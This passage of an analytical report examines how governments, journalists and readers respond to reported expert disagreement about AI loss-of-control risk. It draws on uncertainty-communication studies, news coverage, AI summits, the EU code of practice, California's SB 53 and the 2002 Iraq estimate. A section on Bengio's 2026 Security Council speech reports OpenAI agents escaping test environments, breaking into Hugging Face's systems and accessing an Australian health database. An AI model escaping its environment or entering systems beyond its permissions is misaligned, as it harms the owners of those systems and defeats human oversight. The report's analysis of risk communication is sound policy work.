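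These statements are little evidence of whether experts agree on the size of the risk, because a person could call it real or meaningful at almost any probability. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Experts can agree on such a policy even if their estimates of the risk are very different.

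Asking the same people the same question twice is a better test, and LEAP has done this for AI's overall impact by 2040. It used a scale on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups narrowed from 0.36 to 0.17. Most individuals (74%) stayed within one level of their first answer.

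The scale measures how much AI will matter, not whether people will keep control of it. LEAP's questions about catastrophe closed on 10 June, before most of the year's incidents became public. The survey of national security practitioners also closed before these incidents, and its lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, was sure that they would have influenced the results. LEAP could find out whether they changed its panel's forecasts by asking the June questions again.

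## How readers respond to reported disagreement

Lobbyists can quote the experts who find loss of control over AI implausible, but whether they gain anything from it depends on how people react to expert disagreement. Researchers have tested this in dozens of experiments, mostly with members of the public and mostly on subjects such as vaccines and climate change.

A minister who reads that experts disagree might trust the assessors less, think the risk is smaller, or withdraw support for measures against it. These reactions can occur separately. The minister could trust the assessors more for their candour, lower their estimate of the risk from 20% to 8%, and still support safety tests because they consider 8% too high. An experiment that measures only trust therefore can't show whether disagreement makes readers more likely to dismiss a warning.

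Researchers often report the size of an effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation of the answers. If answers follow a bell curve and half of one group supports a policy, a *d* of −0.12 means about 45% of the other group would support it, and a *d* of −0.5 means about 31% would.

### Trust in experts who contradict each other

Two doctors might both say that a treatment has between a 25% and a 75% chance of working, or one might say 25% and the other 75%. The patient learns about equally little either way, but people tend to prefer the doctors who agree. Smithson (1999), in *Conflict aversion*, found this preference in three studies. Participants also rated contradictory sources as less credible than sources who agreed on something vague. Smithson suggests that people become suspicious of sources who contradict each other, and have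 to disagree with at least one of them.

When the possible outcome was bad, participants split nearly evenly between the two kinds of source. When a bad outcome was highly probable, they preferred the sources who contradicted each other, perhaps because somebody offered hope. Warnings about AI concern bad outcomes, so conflict aversion may matter less for them than the general finding suggests. But participants found contradictory sources less credible whatever the outcome.

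Smithson, Priest and colleagues (2019), in *Ambiguity and Conflict Aversion When Uncertainty Is in the Outcomes*, tested whether more detail would make people less averse to expert disagreement. They asked 470 North American adults to imagine running an art gallery and hiring experts to detect forgeries. One pair of experts was jointly unsure about some of the works, and another pair disagreed about them. In the summaries, for example, the unsure pair said that "between 8 and 12 of the 20 artworks are genuine", while one expert in the other pair said 8 and the other said 12. Participants who saw only a summary preferred the unsure pair in 65% of choices. When they saw the verdicts on every artwork, this fell to 57%. The choices were hypothetical and participants gained nothing by choosing well, but the result gives some support for setting out exactly what experts disagree about.

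These participants compared the two kinds of expert side by side. A government receives only one International AI Safety Report, so it can't compare a version that gives a range of views with one that gives an agreed but vague finding. In an experiment with monetary gambles, *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* found that people overwhelmingly preferred vague odds to contradictory ones when choosing directly between equivalent gambles. When they compared either gamble with a small certain payment, they treated vague and contradictory odds alike. A government that reads only one report may therefore mind disagreement less than the side-by-side studies imply.

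Professional insurers also reacted less strongly than conflict aversion would predict. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked 80 insurers in the United States to price insurance against floods, hurricanes and house fires. Each damaged home would cost the insurer $100,000, and two modelling firms estimated the yearly probability of damage. In one version, both firms said 1%. In another, both said between 0.5% and 2%. In a third, one firm said 0.5% and the other said 2%.

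For one-year cover, the insurers charged on average 25% more when the firms agreed on the range of 0.5% to 2% than when they agreed on 1%, and 30% more when the firms contradicted each other. So the disagreement did not lead the insurers to dismiss the risk. Much of the increase may have arisen because the average of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, which is 25% higher than 1%. The price was only 4.5% higher with contradictory advice than with an agreed range, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

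The effect of disagreement on insurers' opinion of the firms depended on the hazard. For house fires, 58% of insurers agreed that both firms had done their work very well when the firms gave the same figure, compared with 20% when the figures differed. For floods and hurricanes, differing figures made no statistically significant difference to this judgement. Cabantous and colleagues point out that insurers have large records of house fires, so they probably expected competent firms to agree. If so, readers who know how little data there is on loss of control should be more forgiving of experts who disagree. Bengio's team can help these readers by explaining why experts differ, as its rules already require.

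### Trust and numerical ranges

Assessors could also worry that readers will distrust them if they admit any uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read about UK unemployment, tiger numbers in India or global warming. Some read only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also read a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", or a sentence saying that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

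On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in the figure was 4.52 without any mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. Trust in the writers of the report was 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19. Combining the four online experiments, van der Bles and colleagues estimated these effects:

| How the text expressed uncertainty | Trust in the number (*d*) | Trust in the source (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
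| A central figure with a range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A sentence in words | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The fifth experiment ran on the live BBC News website in October 2019. Of 1,531 readers, some read that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, and others read that it had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Those who saw the range considered the figure less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians just as much as the other readers did.

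This gives Bengio's team another reason to add numbers to phrases such as "modest-likelihood". How the numbers are presented may also matter. In one of the experiments, readers trusted a figure less when it was given only as a range, but not when the range appeared beside a central estimate. A report that gives experts' estimates as "from almost zero to more than 50%" might lose less trust if it also gave the median.

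However, the experiments were about facts that statisticians had already measured, and the ranges showed the limits of one source's knowledge, not a dispute between sources. The ranges were also fairly narrow, while experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ by factors of hundreds. In another of the experiments, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range around the unemployment figure, and people did not consider the figure any more or less uncertain. This suggests that readers may not notice how wide a range is, perhaps because they have no way to judge it, so assessors should explain what a wide range means for a decision.

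### Belief in the risk

Disagreement affects what people believe more consistently than it affects whom they trust. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, collected 68 experiments with 38,947 participants and sorted them by the kind of uncertainty in the text. Some texts mentioned gaps in knowledge, some gave a numerical range or probability, some reported disagreement among experts or studies, and a few noted that science can always change.

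In their review, Gustafson and Rice concluded that reporting disagreement had never made a message more persuasive and that giving a numerical range or probability had never made a message less persuasive. Their table contains an apparent exception to each claim. In a 2006 experiment on electromagnetic fields, people who read about disagreement rated the state of scientific knowledge more highly, and in a 1995 study of chemical hazards, a numerical range raised trust in the source but lowered its perceived expertise. The review also counted statistically significant results without averaging effect sizes, and many of the samples were small.

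*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) averaged effect sizes from 43 articles with nearly 63,000 participants. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant.

| What the text mentioned | Perceived uncertainty | Credibility | Attitudes and beliefs | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among experts or evidence | 0.41 | −0.08* | −0.12 | −0.12* |
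| Technical limits, such as a numerical range | 0.13 | −0.06* | −0.15 | 0.04* |
| Gaps in knowledge | 0.29 | 0.09 | −0.05* | −0.07* |

People who read about disagreement clearly noticed it, but their attitudes and beliefs moved only slightly away from the message. The estimated effect on their intention to act was the same size and narrowly missed statistical significance, so the table is no evidence that disagreement affects beliefs but not intentions. The figure of −0.15 for technical limits conflicts with Gustafson and Rice's conclusion, but it comes from only three studies.

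The texts tested had a median length of 123 words. Guo and colleagues found slightly smaller effects on perceived uncertainty and attitudes when the texts were longer. The 2026 edition of Bengio's report is far longer than any of these texts, though many officials will see only a paragraph of it in a briefing.

The effect of reported disagreement also depends on the subject. Gustafson and Rice (2019), in *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics*, gave 2,247 Americans texts about climate change, labels on genetically modified food, and dangerous machinery. Reported disagreement had some negative effects for climate change and none for the other two subjects. People may react more strongly on subjects where they have already taken a side, and it is unclear how far this applies to AI.

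Readers can be right to believe a claim less after learning that experts disagree about it. Gustafson and Rice counted an effect as negative if people became less inclined to believe a message, whether or not the message deserved belief. Suppose a reader learns that four experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 20%, and adopts that figure. The reader then learns that six equally qualified experts put it at 0.1%, and lowers the estimate to the average of all ten, about 8%. Gustafson and Rice would count this as a negative effect, but the reader is now better informed. Disagreement does harm if the reader instead concludes that experts know nothing and that the risk can be ignored.

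Researchers cannot tell these reactions apart from the published averages alone. They would need to ask participants for a probability and compare it with the experts' answers. If participants who read about the ten experts typically answered 8%, assessors could report disagreement without much worry. If participants typically answered 0.1%, they would in effect be ignoring the four worried experts.

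### How readers choose within a range

An average effect can also hide opposite responses in different groups. Gustafson and Rice's review describes a 2015 experiment in which people read that scientists disagreed about the safety of vaccines. Supporters of vaccines became more supportive, and opponents became more opposed.

Readers can also interpret numerical ranges to suit their own views. Dieckmann and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing What You Want to See*, found in two studies that people's motivations and worldviews affected which values within a range they considered most probable. If a report says only that estimates of the probability of a catastrophe run from 0.1% to 20%, a reader who dislikes regulation can assume that most experts are near the bottom, and a reader who fears AI can assume that most are near the top. Skill with numbers did not explain the effect in these studies, so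 assessors cannot assume that well-educated officials are immune to it.

The effect weakened when Dieckmann and colleagues made the correct interpretation clear. Bengio's team could do this by reporting how many experts gave each answer. If they saw the count of six and four, neither reader could decide for themselves where most experts stood.

Baillon and colleagues (2012) found that when sources conflicted, people gave extra weight to those who expressed certainty. In the AI reports, the sceptics' "implausible" sounds more definite than the worried experts' "sufficiently likely that they merit attention". An official could give the sceptics too much weight because of this wording alone, even if the worried experts are equally sure that the risk merits attention.

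### Support for action

In *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) surveyed 1,000 Americans and varied what they read about how far scientists agreed on an environmental problem. Even modest dissent lowered support for a policy to address it. Support was highest among people who read nothing about the scientific debate, apparently because they assumed that nearly all scientists agreed. Aklin and Urpelainen concluded that strengthening a consensus would not increase public support unless sceptics became almost silent.

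This is the clearest evidence that disagreement can weaken support for acting on a warning, but it does not strengthen the case for seeking a consensus on loss of control. If a small minority of dissenters is enough to reduce support, even a few public critics would also weaken the effect of an agreed finding. Such a finding would certainly draw critics, because half the surveyed researchers put the chance of extinction or disempowerment below 5%.

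According to Gustafson and Rice's review, Aklin and Urpelainen presented people with different levels of expert agreement, such as 60%, 80% and 98%. Greater agreement increased support among people who already trusted scientists but reduced it among people with little trust, possibly because near-unanimity looked like collusion to them. These people might find an honest account of dissent more persuasive than a consensus.

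### Messages about consensus

Supporters of consensus messages explain their effect with a theory called the gateway belief model. According to the theory, people who learn that more scientists agree about climate change than they had thought become more convinced that it is real and caused by humans, and more worried about it. These changes then make them more willing to support public action. *The Gateway Belief Model*, by van der Linden and colleagues, tested the theory on 6,301 Americans and reported that the results supported it.

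The model's first step, from seeing the message to giving a higher estimate of scientific agreement, is easier to establish than the later ones because researchers can randomly assign who sees the message but not who becomes worried. If the group that sees the message gives a higher estimate, the message is the cause. But people who already tended to support climate policy may be readier both to accept the message and to report worry, which would produce the same correlations as the later steps. Measuring people's views before and after the message helps, and Rode and colleagues (2021) treat only studies with this design as direct support for the model.

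Researchers then tested the consensus message outside the United States. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) reports an experiment with 10,527 people, recruited online and not representative of their countries. The message substantially reduced misperceptions of scientific agreement (*d* = 0.47). It slightly increased belief in climate change and worry about it, but did not directly increase support for public action. Adding that scientists also consider climate change a crisis had no further effect.

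Even if the gateway model is correct, the effect shrinks at each step from perceived agreement to belief to support. Suppose a message raises perceived agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, each standard deviation of perceived agreement raises belief by 0.2, and each standard deviation of belief raises support by 0.3. The effect on support is then 0.47 × 0.2 × 0.3, or about 0.03 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small by comparing two groups, researchers would need roughly 17,000 people in each. The 27-country test therefore cannot rule out a tiny increase in support, but an increase of that size would only move support from 50% to about 51%, which is unlikely to change many governments' decisions.

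The legal scholar Dan Kahan made a different objection, that talk of consensus polarises people. According to Skeptical Science, the website of Kahan's opponent John Cook, the argument is that liberals are predisposed to welcome the message and conservatives are more likely to reject it. Bolsen and Druckman (2016), in *Partisan Group Identity and Belief in Human-Caused Climate Change*, found some support for this in a nationally representative American sample, where partisan identity, and especially the politicisation of the science, limited the effect of a statement about scientific consensus.

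In the 27-country test, however, the message worked better among people who leaned right and among those who trusted climate scientists less, because these groups began with larger misperceptions. This is evidence against Kahan's objection as it applies to beliefs. It does not contradict Aklin and Urpelainen's result for people with low trust, because that study measured support for a policy, and people can accept that scientists agree about a problem but still reject what governments propose to do about it.

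Many people underestimate how much scientists agree about climate change, and consensus messages correct that error. Assessors have no such consensus to report on the likelihood of loss of control. They could still use consensus messages for agreed findings, such as the UN panel's statement that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI systems are lacking. They could also report the share of surveyed researchers who give catastrophe at least a 5% chance, to correct any mistaken belief that only a few eccentrics worry about it.

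### Experiments on warnings about AI

Recent experiments on AI risk messages have mostly varied the topic rather than how far experts agree about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk performed worst of all the themes. They argue that people engage more with nearer harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. The study concerns how to mobilise the public, and a theme that does this poorly may still describe a serious risk.

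Critics, including Natasha Lennard in 2026, often complain that warnings about existential risk from AI distract people from its present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this complaint and found, as their title states, that *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. An assessor can therefore describe the dispute over loss of control without much fear that readers will stop caring about bias or disinformation.

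*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed audience members about perceived risk, confidence and priorities before and after a Harvard book talk in March 2026. It compared the changes between people who knew more about the subject beforehand and those who knew less. The audience was probably more interested in AI than most people, and there was no comparison group that missed the talk. The survey also did not vary how much disagreement the audience heard about, so it cannot show what effect disagreement had.

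The climate experiments are the nearest substitute, but most of them described dissent from a view that nearly all experts hold. The AI reports describe a dispute in which neither side is a tiny minority. Their readers may also have heard AI experts argue in public for years, in which case they learn nothing new from a report that mentions disagreement, and it should change their views less.

### Officials as readers

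Unlike the volunteers in these experiments, officials have advisers, can read beyond a summary, and may have to defend a decision in public. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that researchers have studied political elites less than the public, AI experts and other elite groups. The insurers are one of the better guides to how officials might respond, since they price uncertain risks as part of their job. Disagreement among their advisers did not lead them to ignore the hazard or charge much more. But an insurer can raise a premium slightly, while a minister often has to approve or reject a law.

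In experiments published in 2019, the political scientist Martin Baekgaard and colleagues asked 954 Danish politicians to interpret figures on public services. The politicians tended to misread figures that contradicted their existing attitudes, and giving them more evidence made the bias stronger. A longer account of the arguments about loss of control over AI might therefore give committed politicians more material to support the view they already hold.

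Politicians sometimes use research. The economist Jonas Hjort and colleagues reported in 2021 on experiments involving 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors were willing to pay for research findings, changed their beliefs after reading them, and gave more weight to studies with larger samples. Telling mayors that reminder letters increase tax payments made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send the letters. The letters were cheap, had a clear effect, and carried no obvious partisan meaning. Requiring AI companies to report serious incidents resembles that policy more than banning the training of larger models does, so evidence about incident reporting may be more likely to change officials' minds.

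The economists Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville found that development policymakers paid too little attention to confidence intervals when they read the results of programme evaluations, and responded more to good news than to bad. An official with the same habits would remember the central estimate of an AI risk, forget the range, and find the sceptics more persuasive than the evidence warrants. To help such an official, an assessor could state separately that some experts put the probability at 20% or more, instead of giving that figure only as the upper end of a range.

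These studies concerned measured results, so none of them shows how officials react when experts disagree about a future catastrophe. The secretariat of the International AI Safety Report could test this before the next edition by randomly giving each official one of three versions of the page on loss of control: a short agreed finding, the current "some experts" wording, or a count of experts with their probabilities. It would then ask the officials how much they trust the report, how likely they think loss of control is, and which precautions they would support.

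The number of officials would limit how small an effect the secretariat could detect. Detecting the average effect of disagreement on attitudes (*d* = 0.12) with 80% probability takes about 1,100 people in each group, while detecting a *d* of 0.5 takes about 63. A test with 200 officials could therefore show whether the wording makes a large difference to them, and researchers could look for smaller effects among members of the public.

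## What governments and the press have done with the reports

Nobody has tested how governments or the press respond to the same AI report written in two versions, one presenting consensus and the other expert disagreement. Headlines, laws, summit statements and speeches offer some indirect evidence. They can show whether people used a report and which parts they chose, but not what those people would have done with a different version.

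### Headlines

In May 2024 several news outlets led with the disagreement. Karadeglija (2024) began a story for the Canadian Press news agency, *No expert consensus on AI risks, trajectory ‘remarkably uncertain’*, by saying that experts couldn't agree on the risk AI poses. Global News ran the same story as *Will AI help or harm us?*, and the trade magazine Computer Weekly took a similar angle in *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety*. Someone who read only these headlines would not have known that Bengio's contributors agreed on anything, though Karadeglija did mention, near the end, their consensus that existing systems posed no risk of loss of control.

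Other headlines about the same report did not mention the disagreement, including Hemmadi's *Bengio’s landmark report clocks pace of AI advances, potential risks* (2024) and The Wire Report's *International cooperation needed to tackle uncertain future of AI, says expert report* (2024). The Wire Report article also said that dealing with the risks required "robust regulation", although the project's rules barred the contributors from recommending policy.

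In 2026 some headlines presented firm findings. The headline of heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* called existing safety practices insufficient, omitting the first part of Bengio and colleagues' description, "improving but insufficient". Government Transformation's *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities* turned the assessment into a warning. In *Disappointed But Not Surprised*, the newsletter writer equitablefutures described the report as "the international scientific consensus" on AI risks. That is fair for the core findings, on which Bengio and colleagues reported "a high degree of convergence", but not for loss of control.

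However, some coverage still reported uncertainty and disagreement. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* began with the report's description of AI's trajectory as "deeply uncertain". The law firm Covington told clients on its blog, Inside Privacy, that experts' views on the likelihood of loss of control vary widely. A dozen articles are also too few to establish a trend from disagreement to consensus.

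Each edition contains both agreed findings and disagreements, so an editor can accurately lead with either. "Experts disagree" has the advantage of being short and easy to understand. "Experts agree that today's systems cannot cause loss of control but disagree about future ones" is more informative but too long for most headlines. If Bengio's team wants newspapers to report both the agreement and the disagreement, it probably has to write a short summary of both itself.

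### Summits, codes and laws

Five days after the interim report came out, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a joint statement at the Seoul summit. They recognised that severe risks could arise if AI systems evaded human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. Ministers named this risk although the report's contributors had just told them that experts disagreed about how likely it was. However, they committed themselves to very little by saying only that it "could" arise.

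The Paris summit of February 2025 paid the subject less attention. Its closing statement mentioned neither the report nor loss of control, although the 2025 edition had come out less than two weeks earlier. The statement did commend the two previous summits' work on safety and note companies' voluntary commitments. France, the host, had broadened the agenda to include jobs, energy and public-interest AI, so the omissions may reflect French priorities more than the way the report described disagreement. The UK, which provides the report's secretariat, declined to sign, partly because it thought the statement did too little on national security.

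Before governments adopted a declaration at the India summit a year later, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters that there was "huge consensus" on it. Common Dreams reported that he hoped more than 80 countries would endorse it. This consensus among governments on a political text is not evidence that their experts agreed about AI.

Governments often mention the report without using its findings. The UK and Australia, for example, have mentioned it to show that they took part. In a statement to the Security Council in September 2025, the UK Government (2025) listed it beside the AI Security Institute as part of the country's mission to build resilience, and named Bengio as the report's chair. *International AI safety report 2026*, a page about the 2026 edition from Australia's Department of Industry, names the country's panel member and the Australian organisations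 that contributed.

Binding and semi-binding rules provide better evidence because they require someone to act. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that follow it must always assess four risks from their most capable models, including loss of control, even if they consider loss of control implausible. The code also asks companies for an estimate of each risk's probability and severity, in numbers or in words, which the International AI Safety Report has never given governments.

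Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the code, and Marietje Schaake of Stanford University chaired another. Schaake had responded to the interim report by calling for action while "much remains unclear", according to the 2024 article in Computer Weekly. Ideas from the report may therefore have reached the code through the people who worked on both, so counting citations may understate the report's influence.

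California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. Rishi Bommasani, a contributor to the 2025 edition of Bengio's report, was a lead writer of their response, the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. Like the 2025 edition, it groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. Newsom then signed SB 53, which drew on its recommendations. The law requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, defined as risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The definition includes incidents in which a model evades the control of its developer or user.

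Legislators could adopt these rules without settling the dispute among experts. Both the code and the law treat loss of control as possible and require companies to check for it. That burden is small enough for a legislator to support whether they put the probability of loss of control at 1% or 50%. Neither the code nor the law requires a company to stop training a model because of how likely experts think loss of control is, so the rules are not evidence that a range of expert views is enough to justify such a burdensome measure.

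### Why the United States left the panel

Bengio confirmed that the US government had commented on drafts of the 2026 report but declined to support the final version. The Department of Commerce did not answer a journalist's request for an explanation. One of the department's officials served on the 2025 panel, but the US has no nominee on the 2026 panel.

The more likely explanation is that the administration had turned against international work on AI safety in general, though officials may have objected to something in the text. The 2025 edition came out nine days after Donald Trump returned to office, so the previous administration had chosen the American nominee. Two weeks later, at the Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, 2025). The United States also refused to sign the summit's declaration (Gizmodo,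 *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It*).

The administration has since taken the same position elsewhere. At the Security Council in September 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". New York University's Center on International Cooperation quotes him in *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). No official has given this position as the reason for leaving the panel, so the link is still an inference from timing and from what the administration did in similar cases.

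In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC, even though American delegates had helped to approve IPCC summaries line by line for more than three decades. This weakens an argument that supporters of agreed findings might make, that a firmer report would have been harder to abandon.

### Bengio at the Security Council

On 23 September 2026 Bengio told the Security Council that "the dangers are real and imminent" and made three proposals that could not appear in the report he chairs. He called for governments to license frontier AI, as they do medicines, aviation and nuclear energy, and to require developers to carry liability insurance. He also wanted developers to demonstrate to independent experts that a system is safe before training it.

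A week before his speech to the Council, Yoshua Bengio told Agence France-Presse that humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls (RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026)). In February, he and his colleagues had written that experts disagreed greatly about how likely loss of control was. In the speech, he acknowledged this only briefly, saying that "the future remains uncertain and debated", and did not mention the International AI Safety Report.

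Bengio may have become more worried between February and September because the evidence had changed. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. A scientist is also free to hold a firm opinion on a question that other scientists dispute. But Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) introduced him as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel. Ambassadors could easily have mistaken his view for that of the panel, which had written only that catastrophic outcomes were possible.

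It is not clear that decision-makers paid more attention to the speech than to the report. Stanciuc led with Bengio, but Reuters quoted him after the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Associated Press's story, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* by Borenstein and Peltz (2026), quoted the company heads and several ministers but did not mention Bengio. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, also responded to the companies, telling the Council, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." Kratsios replied that worries about control were no reason to pause development or create new global governance.

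Miliband's remark suggests that he gave weight to who was speaking. The head of an AI company appears to speak against his own commercial interest when he tells governments that AI could endanger humanity. Bengio acknowledged that many people suspect such warnings are a marketing stunt, but told the Council that independent experts had validated the agents' behaviour. Neither he nor the executives gave a probability.

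Delegates were paying more attention to AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of the 194 statements in that week's General Assembly debate mentioned it, up from five in the debate four years earlier. But the UN panel had just published a brief about the attack on Hugging Face, and on the day of the Council meeting Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health database. Nobody can separate the effect of one speech from the effects of these events, let alone isolate the effect of a report published in February.

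*We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the UK Prime Minister's Office on 30 November, sets out Andy Burnham's call for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The proposed agreement would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Bengio had asked for all of these, but the main elements do not include his proposals for licensing and compulsory insurance. Bengio's speech cannot have prompted the whole plan, because Miliband told the same Council meeting that the UK would make control of AI central to its G20 presidency.

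Burnham's call also does not depend on experts agreeing about how likely loss of control is. He warned that AI *could* be close to improving itself without human direction. Bengio's team has described this possibility since 2024, and a government that accepts that it could happen can reasonably want an agreement in place before it does. Burnham has been slower to propose a domestic law. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), from Business Quarter, reports that he wants international principles to come before the AI bill that a parliamentary committee requested in September.

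### The 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq

Governments can also ignore disagreement that a report sets out clearly. The best-documented example is the US intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons. Senators asked for it in September 2002, as Congress was deciding whether to authorise an invasion, and the intelligence agencies wrote it in about three weeks.

Most of the agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research disagreed, writing that Iraq's known activities did not "add up to a compelling case" that the country was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear weapons programme. The agencies printed this dissent with the estimate's key judgments and named the bureau.

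Three days after finishing the classified estimate, they published a much shorter version for the public.

| Question | Classified estimate | Public version |
|---|---|---|
| Was Iraq rebuilding its nuclear programme? | Most agencies thought so, but the State Department's bureau found the evidence inadequate | "All intelligence experts agree that Iraq is seeking nuclear weapons" |
| Why was Iraq buying aluminium tubes? | Most agencies thought they were for enriching uranium, but the Department of Energy and the State Department's bureau thought they probably were not | Most specialists think they are for enriching uranium, "but some believe" they are for conventional weapons |
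| Were Iraq's drones mainly for spreading chemical or biological agents? | Most agencies thought this probable, but Air Force intelligence disagreed | No mention of the disagreement |

In the first row, the public version described agreement that did not exist. In the second, it was accurate but omitted the most useful fact, which was that the "some" who doubted that the tubes were for enriching uranium included experts at the Department of Energy, who knew more about enrichment than anyone else in the government. A reader who had known this might have trusted the minority. Readers of the AI reports also can't tell who "some experts" are.

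Members of Congress could read the classified version, but few did. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators had read beyond the five-page summary. Bob Graham, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, read the classified version and later said that the differences between the two versions contributed to his vote against the war. Congress authorised the use of force by large majorities within ten days of the classified estimate.

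After the invasion, American inspectors concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The State Department's bureau had been right to doubt the nuclear evidence, though it had shared the mistaken belief that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee found that the agencies had misrepresented their judgments by removing caveats from the public version.

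The case does not show that dissent is useless. The agencies removed most of it before the public could read the estimate, and many members of Congress had probably already decided how to vote. A president who wanted to invade might have done so whatever the estimate contained. It is also unclear what would have happened if the agencies could publish only what they all accepted. They might have settled on a weak sentence about Iraq's ambitions, which would have been less useful to supporters of the war, or the State Department's bureau might have dropped its dissent.

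The case does show that reported disagreement is most likely to disappear when somebody shortens the report. Bengio's team writes its own executive summaries, so it can make sure they mention disputes. But a civil servant who condenses the summary into a one-page briefing can still leave out the disputes, or keep the phrase "some experts" and cut their reasons. A sentence such as "8 of the 30 writers put the probability above 10%" would be harder to shorten misleadingly, because much of the information is in the number.

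### What governments did with the IPCC's findings

Governments can adopt an agreed numerical finding from a scientific report almost unchanged. At the 2023 UN climate conference in Dubai, they recognised that limiting warming to 1.5°C requires cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 43% by 2030 and 60% by 2035, compared with 2019, using figures from the IPCC's sixth assessment. Anyone can now compare a country's plans with those figures. Diplomats could not adopt a similar benchmark from the AI reports' statements about loss of control, because those statements contain no figures.

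Governments have been less willing to act on the figures. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60% since 1990, when the IPCC published its first assessment. They might have risen further without the IPCC, which helped make the case for subsidies that later made solar power cheap. But nobody can observe what would have happened without it, and Chinese industrial policy also lowered the price of solar panels.

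Governments can resist a policy without disputing the science behind it. In 1997, two years after the IPCC reported a "discernible human influence" on the climate, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or that set no limits for developing countries. The senators' stated objections were about cost and fairness, so firmer scientific findings would not have resolved them.

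Governments do not always support findings they have already approved. Two months after the IPCC's members approved the summary of its 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference in Poland "welcome" the report and would agree only to "note" it.

Governments have also acted before scientists agreed. In its 1990 assessment, the IPCC agreed that emissions would warm the planet, but not on whether that warming was already visible. It expected that it would take a decade or more to detect the enhanced greenhouse effect unequivocally in observations. Two years later, more than 150 governments signed the UN's climate convention.

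The convention required governments to publish regular inventories of their emissions but set no binding limits on them. Negotiators later used the inventories to set national targets and check whether countries had met them. Governments could do something similar for AI by agreeing to report serious incidents. The United States and China have already made a narrow deal on AI incidents, according to the Center on International Cooperation, even though the US government rejects global governance of AI and experts still disagree about loss of control.
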